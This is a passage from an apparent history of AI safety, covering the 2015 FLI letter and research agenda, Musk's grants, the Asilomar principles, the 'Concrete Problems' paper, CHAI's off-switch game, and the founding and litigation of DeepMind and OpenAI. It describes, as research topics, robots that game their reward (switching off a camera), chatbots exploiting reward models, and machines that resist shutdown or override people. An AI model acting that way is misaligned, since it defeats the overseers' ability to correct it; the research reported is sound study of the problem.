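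A participant from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded that the organisers circulated an open letter at the meeting. Attendees also contributed to a longer paper on research priorities. The meeting passed no formal resolution.

Accounts differ slightly on who paid for the conference. The conference page thanks Tallinn, FLI and CSER for "funding and organizational support". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the money came from "FLI and CSER's Jaan Tallinn", which could mean the institute and Tallinn or only Tallinn, who belonged to both organisations. Another version of his article, published by CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, says that FLI and CSER organised the meeting and Tallinn funded it. All three accounts name Tallinn, so he very probably paid for most or all of it.

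### What the letter asked for

The letter has four short paragraphs. The first two describe progress in AI in terms familiar to researchers and attribute it to the success of statistical methods. The signatories then say that the benefits could be huge and that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable". They recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They conclude that this research is timely and can start now.

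The letter makes no prediction about AGI or superintelligence and gives no dates or probabilities. It does not call for a slowdown or for government regulation. Its strongest word for danger is "pitfalls", and it does not specify what they are.

Tegmark wanted a text that people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside people like Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name. The letter's mild wording let sceptics sign without conceding anything about extinction, and signing let them tell the public that the profession was behaving responsibly. Researchers also had little reason to oppose its call for more research. The list of early signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Magazine* letter begins with Russell and the president of AAAI, while Bostrom is 45th and Yudkowsky 48th, so a computer scientist who glanced at the first page would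 have seen mostly colleagues.

The letter was so broad that LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign it while disagreeing about almost everything it left out. Still, the signatures showed that leading researchers thought safety a respectable subject, which few of them would have said in public five years earlier.

The letter eventually drew more than 11,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's copy is wrongly dated October 2015, most likely because the institute reorganised its website that autumn and the pages took the date of the move. The site gives its report on the January conference an October 2015 date too.

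Early press coverage was fairly careful, and the *Guardian*'s headline used the word "pitfalls". The BBC was less accurate and reported that experts had pledged to "rein in" AI research, when they had asked for more of it. The tone changed on 15 January, when Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) began by saying that he had donated the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks". socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) noted that he had compared AI to "summoning the demon" the previous October. An item on Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page said that he wanted to keep AI from "going full Skynet", after the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

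The connection journalists drew between the letter and these fears was real. Musk had signed the letter, and *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quoted him saying that he was giving the money because leading AI researchers had said safety was important. Most newspapers paid more attention to Musk, a celebrity donor to FLI who spoke of demons, than to the letter, which avoided the subject.

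### The research priorities paper

The Future of Life Institute attached a longer paper to the letter, in which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI gave examples of the research they had in mind. They divided the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part begins with economics and law, and most of its questions don't concern superintelligence.

| Heading | Example |
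|---|---|
| Labour market forecasting | Which jobs will machines take over first, and what will happen to wages? |
| Other market disruptions | Which complex and lucrative markets, such as insurance, could AI upset? |
| Policy for adverse effects | Why do some groups who do not need to work, such as many citizens of Qatar, flourish or fail to? |
| Economic measures | Does GDP per head still measure welfare in a heavily automated economy? |
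| Liability for autonomous vehicles | If self-driving cars halve 40,000 yearly US road deaths, who answers for the 20,000 that remain? |
| Machine ethics | How should a car weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, costly damage? |
| Autonomous weapons | Can anyone define autonomy precisely enough to ban it? |
| Privacy | What should limit systems that can interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails? |
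| Professional ethics | What part should computer scientists play in the law and ethics of AI? |

A further heading on public policy asks how to judge a policy, for example by whether anyone can verify that companies comply with it.

The remaining short-term priorities concern making software behave as intended, under the headings verification, validity, security and control. The long-term part uses the same four headings. Much of the document's persuasive force comes from this repetition, which presents the control of a superintelligence as a harder version of problems that software engineers already work on.

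Verification means proving that a program meets its specification, or in the paper's words, "Did I build the system right?" Computer scientists had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The long-term problem is verifying a program that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Ideally, it would prove that each new version is as trustworthy as the last, but Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult. Roughly, a consistent system of logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot straightforwardly certify a successor that reasons by the same rules.

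Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" Suppose an engineer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up. If it can also empty its container, it earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and collecting it again. A proof that the robot meets its specification would not help, because the specification is wrong. In the long term the specification would have to include much of what people care about, and nobody can write that down. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested that a machine might instead infer people's preferences by watching how they behave, a method Stuart Russell had proposed in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

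"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" includes among its short-term examples of security research the use of machine learning to detect intruders and analyse malicious software. In the long term the attacker might be the AI system itself, so the paper proposes research on "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts. Control covers what people can do after they have made a mistake. The short-term example is how a self-driving car should return control to its driver, and the long-term one is a system that resists being switched off, a problem MIRI was studying.

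The long-term part mentions an intelligence explosion but also quotes the 2009 panel's scepticism about it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that few people could confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, because experts had a poor record of ruling things out, but they did not claim that it was likely. For example, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The paper compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy although they do not expect a fire.

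The comparison with fire insurance justifies spending a modest sum, which is all they asked for. It doesn't show how much to spend, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody has such a figure for AGI. The Rutherford example is also one-sided. Experts have wrongly ruled out many inventions, but AI researchers have just as often wrongly promised human-level machines within twenty years.

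### Musk's gift and the first grants

FLI distributed Musk's money through an open competition, which it describes as the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and FLI funded 37 projects in July 2015.

Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and published an unusually frank account of it. The first round was to distribute about $6 million of the $10 million. Open Philanthropy thought that too many good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000, bringing the total to about $7.2 million. *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, a news report on the Oxford Martin School's site, wrongly implied that the whole $10 million would pay for the 37 projects.

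The largest award in that report was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human machines. Heather Roff, a specialist in military ethics, received $136,000 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over weapons. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant for work on superintelligent systems, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University won one for making AI systems explain their decisions. Three projects studied machines that learn what people want by observing them.

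The competition was also hurried. Musk's gift required FLI to spend $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to use up the budget on one- or two-year projects. FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners, although deep learning had made the whole subject seem urgent.

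Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher, helped read applications for Open Philanthropy as its technical adviser. A year later, he and five colleagues published a list of safety problems focused on modern machine learning.

Open Philanthropy did not expect to know with any confidence whether the projects had succeeded, because their main purpose was to build a field. The number of applicants, 300, is therefore probably the most informative result. Few of them can have worked on AI safety before, and the money gave them a reason to start. Some had surely relabelled research they were already doing, though, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found funding elsewhere.

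### The Asilomar principles and *Life 3.0*

In January 2017 FLI brought a larger group to Asilomar, where Horvitz's panel had met in 2009. CSER (2017) called the meeting a sequel to the one in Puerto Rico. This time the participants voted on a list of principles that the organisers had drawn up from earlier reports and attendees' comments. FLI kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23 in three groups.

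Five of the 23 Asilomar principles concern research, including one that competing teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen cover ethics and values, including that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. The last five cover what FLI called longer-term issues. They hold that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and that systems able to improve themselves need strict control. The final principle is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity.

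The 2015 letter did not mention existential risk. Two years later, Hassabis, LeCun, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and well over a thousand other AI and robotics researchers signed a list of 23 principles, one of which did. The subject had become easier for mainstream researchers to raise, although many signatories probably cared more about the other 22 principles.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts the Asilomar principles among the most influential of their kind and writes that California "unanimously" adopted legislation in support of them in August 2018. The legislature passed a resolution, which expressed approval but was not binding. The principles themselves are not binding either. Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist then at the University of Tübingen, compared 22 sets of AI guidelines in 2020, including these, and objected that such documents almost never come with any means of enforcement.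 A company could pledge to avoid a race and still race, since no one would check. Others complained that a few hundred people invited by FLI, most of them from rich Western countries, had no standing to set principles for humanity. FLI could fairly answer that it had only published a proposal, though it then promoted that proposal to governments.

Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017, made the case for this work to general readers. He sorts living things by what they can redesign. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because their bodies and behaviour come from evolution. Humans are Life 2.0, because they can learn skills and languages within a lifetime but can change their bodies only a little. Life 3.0 would be able to redesign its hardware as well as its software, and Tegmark thinks AI could create it this century. He defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals and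 argues that it depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. On that view, nothing in physics prevents machines from surpassing people.

Like Bostrom, Max Tegmark worries more about a capable machine with the wrong goals than about a malicious one. He divides the problem of giving a machine the right goals into three parts: it has to learn what people want, adopt that as its own goal, and keep the goal as it becomes more intelligent.

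Much of the book is about what people should want. It opens with a story in which a company's secret AI earns a fortune, first from small online jobs and then from making films, and ends up running the world. Later Tegmark describes a dozen possible outcomes, including a benevolent machine dictator, humans kept like zoo animals, and a single AI whose only task is to prevent others from being built. He does not pick a favourite, and invites readers to choose.

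This way of discussing the future is more open-minded than a prediction of doom, and it probably reached readers whom Bostrom's book would have put off. But the opening story depends on one project pulling far ahead of everyone else, the same disputed assumption about a fast takeoff that Hanson attacked in 2008. Readers who doubt it have less reason to think that one company's choices would determine the outcome.

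FLI's vocabulary changed along with its ambitions. Its 2015 conference was about "the future of AI" and its 2017 conference about "beneficial AI". A second grant programme in 2018 focused on AGI, and a third conference, back in Puerto Rico in January 2019, was explicitly about "beneficial AGI".

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed research problems in safety to show that an ordinary machine-learning laboratory could start on them at once. Amodei and Chris Olah, who both worked at Google's AI laboratory, Google Brain, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper covered only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

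"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately avoided superintelligence. It argued that accidents could be discussed without such extreme scenarios, and that bringing them up led to speculation that lacked precision. It described FHI and MIRI as working at "a more philosophical level", with little application to current systems. It presented its own research as likely to be useful against both near-term and long-term dangers.

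Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. Like much of the AI of the time, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Five things can go wrong:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it shuts off its camera.
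- **Scalable oversight.** People cannot check every decision, such as whether to throw away a sweet wrapper or a lost phone, so the robot has to behave well with only occasional supervision.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Methods it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Stopping a robot from breaking a vase is harder than it looks. The designer could subtract points for breaking vases, but the room also contains sockets, walls, laptops and many other things the robot could damage. A more general remedy is to subtract points for any change to the room, but a robot with that rule would try to prevent all change, including changes other people make, and might stop someone from moving a chair. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if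 the robot had done nothing. That requires defining "doing nothing", and for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be the most harmful choice.

Amodei and colleagues then considered penalizing the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. Information theory has a measure of influence called empowerment, which is roughly the number of distinguishable outcomes an agent can bring about. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes allows only two outcomes, pressed or not pressed, so it scores almost nothing. The penalty could even give the robot a reason to smash the vase, since that would remove the option of breaking it later. None of the remedies worked as stated, and the six researchers proposed testing improved versions in simple simulated rooms with obstacles that changed each time.

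*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), from DeepMind, took up this kind of test with a set of small simulated worlds in which a program moves around a grid. Several were built on problems from the list. In some, the reward the program sees differs from a hidden score for what the designer wanted. Two standard learning programs collected the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score, as expected, since nothing in their design dealt with the difference. The result was still useful because people who built better programs could now show an improvement.

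*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report from Google DeepMind, still explained AI accidents using the 2016 framework's categories and its cleaning robot example. It also noted that a later survey defined safety more broadly, to include monitoring and effects on society. The 2016 framework leaves those out. It assumes a well-meaning designer whose machine goes wrong, and doesn't cover a company that gets exactly the behaviour it asked for and harms people with it.

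Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", co-founded Anthropic, now one of the largest AI companies, in 2021. The paper's list of problems had made safety look like normal machine learning, which was a large part of its appeal to colleagues. Russell doubted that patching one failure at a time would be enough for much more capable systems.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

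In August 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with colleagues at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy provided about $5.5 million. Russell thought the usual way of building AI was fundamentally flawed. Researchers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can, so any mistake in the objective becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. He wanted machines to pursue what people want while remaining partly uncertain about what that is.

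His group had given this idea a mathematical form a few months earlier in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between a person and a robot. Both score points according to the person's preferences, but at the start only the person knows them. Both therefore do best when she teaches the robot and it learns from her. The group proved that doing the task perfectly, as if she were alone, is generally not the person's best strategy. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee, for example, might point out where the filters are, which she would have no reason to do if she were alone.

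The group applied the same idea to Bostrom's point that a machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, or, as Russell put it, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes when the robot is unsure whether its plan is good for the person. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to press the switch.

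Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person it works for and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks first, a sensible person will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore expects to do better by leaving its off switch alone.

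This holds generally. If U is the value of the plan to her, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of acting (the average of U) and switching off (0). Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. MIRI's researchers had only managed to make an agent indifferent to the switch. The Berkeley group gave their robot a positive reason to keep it, because the robot treats her decision to press the switch as information about what she wants. If it treated the press as a random event, like a lightning strike, it would have no such reason.

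The result depends on the person being a good judge. If she decides correctly with probability *q*, asking in this example is worth 10*q* − 4, so it beats acting only when *q* is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. The threshold also rises as the robot becomes more confident. A robot that is 99% sure its plan is good gains from asking only if the person is right more than 99% of the time. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is confident and wrong about her preferences will override her when she could have corrected it.

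In 2017 the safety researcher Ryan Carey showed that a robot's incentive to accept shutdown can disappear if the programmers have made an error in the model from which it learns preferences. This is a serious limitation, because an off switch is most needed when the programmers have made an error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a compatible result for people who reason imperfectly. It proved that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone, but not that it is sufficient.

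*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), also from DeepMind, raised a different problem with the cooperative game, which assumes that the person knows her own preferences exactly. Real people are usually not aware of all their preferences and may find it easier to show them than to state them. The paper kept Russell's emphasis on communicating what the user wants, but proposed that the machine learn a reward from the user's feedback and then train on that reward.

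Russell presented the whole argument to general readers in *Human Compatible* (October 2019). He calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model" and compares it to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. He proposes three principles instead: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. He says these are guidelines for designers, not laws to program into machines.

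Russell also gives present-day examples. A social media program that maximises clicks can do so by showing people what they like, but also by gradually changing them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks this has happened, with political extremism as one result. The example illustrates how a fixed objective could do harm without superintelligence, although how far such programs have changed people's politics is still disputed.

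Russell answers readers who think AGI is too distant to worry about by saying that if astronomers discovered an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's size and when it will hit, but a sceptic can say that people who start work on AI safety decades early don't know what the systems will be like. Russell's own research is open to this objection because it describes machines that reason explicitly about probabilities and preferences, while the most capable systems since then have been large neural networks, in which neither is easy to find.

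Russell also acknowledges problems with relying on human preferences. People's preferences conflict, so a machine that serves everyone has to weigh one person against another. People act against their own interests, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Some also enjoy the suffering of others, and Russell suggests that machines should ignore such preferences. These are old questions in moral philosophy, and he does not claim to have solved them.

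Companies have adopted part of the idea. They now commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better and building a model of those judgements, so the goal comes from human preferences. But they usually then train the chatbot to score as highly as possible on that model, and it can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, much as the cleaning robot does when it shuts off its camera. Russell influenced teaching more directly. The first chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook with Norvig explains why a machine with a fixed objective is dangerous, and why a better one would be uncertain about what people want.

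## DeepMind and OpenAI: founding a laboratory for the sake of safety

Safety research protects people only if the developers of advanced AI use it, and in the early 2010s nobody knew who those developers would be. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI expected somebody to build AGI whatever the existential-risk institutes advised. They wanted it to be people who took the danger seriously, so they set out to build AGI themselves.

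On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI added in its 2018 Charter that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

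The argument depends on four conditions. Others must be likely to build the technology at about the same time anyway. A lead must be useful for safety, for example because the leader can use some of it for testing. The careful people must stay careful once they need investors and customers, or someone must be able to make them. And their joining in must not speed up everyone else so much that it cancels the benefit of their care.

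That last condition can easily fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one would have a 10% chance. If the careful company enters and has a 30% chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17%. But if the competition makes both companies cut corners, adding four percentage points to each one's risk, the total is 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody had real figures for these probabilities in 2010 or 2015, or has them now.

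### DeepMind and its ethics board

Shane Legg had worried about AGI for years before he helped found DeepMind. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, ended by discussing the dangers, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his work. In a 2011 interview on *LessWrong*, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to end in disaster, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

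Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, when both were researching neuroscience at University College London. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a family friend of Hassabis who had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet the investor Peter Thiel, one of its backers. Thiel soon invested in the company, and Jaan Tallinn did so later.

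Hassabis had reasons to build AI apart from safety, because he thought it could help solve almost every other scientific problem. He has told interviewers that he imagined slowing down as systems approached human level, so that the best scientists could examine them in detail before anyone went further. This plan only works if the careful laboratory is far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken. DeepMind needed a great deal of money and computing power to get that far ahead, and in January 2014 it sold itself to Google.

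DeepMind's founders reportedly attached conditions to the sale, including the ethics board. Suleyman said in 2015 that the terms also barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, the *Economist*'s magazine, that the two companies had also signed an "Ethics and Review Agreement", which would give the ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created. Google has never published the agreement, so outsiders can't check how firmly it was worded.

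The board did very little, as far as outsiders can tell. Neither company published a list of its members, although journalists repeatedly asked for one. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Musk hosted a first meeting at SpaceX in 2015 and came away convinced that the board was a sham. He was hardly a neutral judge, because by the end of that year he was co-chair of a rival laboratory.

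DeepMind's leaders then spent several years trying to get a more independent legal structure, partly so that no single company would control a very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

DeepMind built a respected safety research team, and Legg was closely involved in it. But he and his co-founders had asked for a body that could hold Google to its promises, and they had to rely on Google to set it up. After selling the company, they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

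### The founding of OpenAI

Musk said he had invested in DeepMind mainly to keep an eye on it, and he had tried to stop its sale to Google. He has often said that Google's co-founder Larry Page, in an argument, called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Page has not given his own version. Musk had come to think that Google was the company most likely to build AGI and would be the wrong owner for it.

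In February 2015, three months before his email to Musk, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wanted governments to regulate its development. He proposed to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, and whose staff would be paid like start-up employees if it succeeded. In June he suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should govern it and that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

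That summer they discussed the plan over dinner in Menlo Park, California, with researchers and Greg Brockman, who had just left the payments company Stripe. By Brockman's account, the guests spent much of the evening considering whether it was too late to compete with Google and DeepMind, and found no decisive reason why it was. Ilya Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's research director, despite a large counter-offer.

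OpenAI was announced as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They said their backers had committed $1 billion, of which they expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The figure was Musk's idea. He had told Altman in November that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

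OpenAI has put its total donations at about $130 million, roughly an eighth of the $1 billion announced, and Musk did not cover the shortfall. He gave $38 million, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. OpenAI had earlier said only that it received less than $45 million from him. The $1 billion was a commitment, and the announcement was careful about spending, but the figure made the laboratory look many times richer than it was when it was trying to hire people away from Google.

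The founders' plan for safety also differed from Bostrom's. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it, so that no small group could dominate the rest. This makes some sense if the danger is a tyrant with a powerful tool, but it makes things worse if the danger is a machine that pursues the wrong goal and cannot be corrected, because it gives everyone the means to build one. Bostrom made this point to *Wired* the next spring, comparing open publication to giving everyone a button that could harm the world.

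OpenAI's leaders had noticed the problem too. In January 2016, after reading a critical essay on the subject, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He thought it was fine not to share the science, though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The exchange became public eight years later.

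### Control and money, 2016 to 2018

Most of what outsiders know about the founders' private motives comes from emails and diary entries that the two sides published or filed during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Each side chose documents that embarrassed the other, so the selection probably exaggerates the quarrels and leaves out much ordinary work. But the founders wrote these documents years before anyone sued, so they are better evidence than what the same people said afterwards.

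Fear of Google appears throughout these documents, and it is usually about who will control AGI. The accidents that worried Russell and MIRI come up far less often. In February 2016, while urging his colleagues to raise salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a leading professional at a one-against-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. By then the founders had concluded that progress depended heavily on computing power, and that AGI might cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they could raise in donations. Musk called the win a triggering event for OpenAI's next step, and the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief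 executive.

Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman on 20 September. They reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" of the kind he feared from Hassabis, and said it would be a bad idea to create a structure that could let Musk become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied that he had had enough. They could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote back that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

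Brockman's private diary from these months is more awkward for OpenAI. In one entry he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, and in another, from November, he worried about assuring Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared public purpose.) OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had cut the entries to remove their context. The entries read as the notes of someone arguing with himself, and OpenAI did not set up its for-profit company until sixteen months later. But they show that at least one founder was thinking about a personal fortune and about what he could honestly tell the main donor.

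According to the *International Business Times*' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), Musk sought control of OpenAI in early 2018, through either a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or a merger with Tesla, his car company. But according to the emails, the negotiations over a majority stake took place in autumn 2017. By early 2018 Musk was arguing that OpenAI was sure to fail against Google without Tesla's money. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and in February Musk left the board.

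### The Charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid concentrating power. It also said it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

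OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race in which nobody had time for precautions. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

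This clause addresses the problem that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled at FHI, in which more teams usually meant more danger. If every laboratory made and kept such a promise, they would not race each other in the final stage. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values, how close that rival is, and on what terms to help. A laboratory that believes it is more careful than its rivals will seldom judge that one of them qualifies, and OpenAI has never invoked the clause.

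In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Its leaders said they needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form suited them. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any return above that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors were to have lower caps. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. In a notice, the company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

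Capping returns at 100 times the investment means little for an ordinary company, since hardly any investment returns that much. The cap would matter if AGI produced the enormous wealth the founders expected. OpenAI also needed investors to believe such wealth was possible, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. So the structure protected the nonprofit's claim on the profits of AGI fairly well, but did much less to protect the nonprofit's independence from the investors who paid for its computers.

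In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Microsoft offered to hire him and any employees who followed, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and most of its members left. The directors formally had all the powers the 2019 structure was supposed to give them, but they could not use them because the staff and the money would have gone elsewhere.

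OpenAI removed the profit caps in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the directors.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in a California court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and then turning it into a business for their own benefit. In October 2025 OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial (OpenAI, 2025), and she refused in January 2026.

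Musk dropped his accusation of fraud on the eve of the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint, Fortune (2026) reported. These were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the allegation that the defendants had used money given for a public purpose in some other way. The fraud claim would have tested the founders' sincerity most directly, because Musk would have had to prove that they meant to deceive him.

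The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make the defendants pay as much as $134 billion, which he said should go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had donated without conditions and had himself proposed a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. They said he was suing to help xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023.

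On 18 May nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years over unjust enrichment, so the conduct he complained of had to occur after August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk said he discovered the broken promise only in 2022. According to the legal website FindLaw, OpenAI produced evidence that he knew of the change by 2021.

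The verdict form told the jurors to stop once they had answered yes to the questions about time, as the legal publisher Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission or whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly. They also did not rule on the accusation that Microsoft had helped, which failed along with the trust claim, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted in bad faith by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* said the jurors found OpenAI "not liable" for breaching the trust, which is true only in the sense that the claim had expired.

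The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict from the bench and confirmed it in a written order on 20 May. Michigan Public (2026) quoted her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding about the dates. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its donors' trust.

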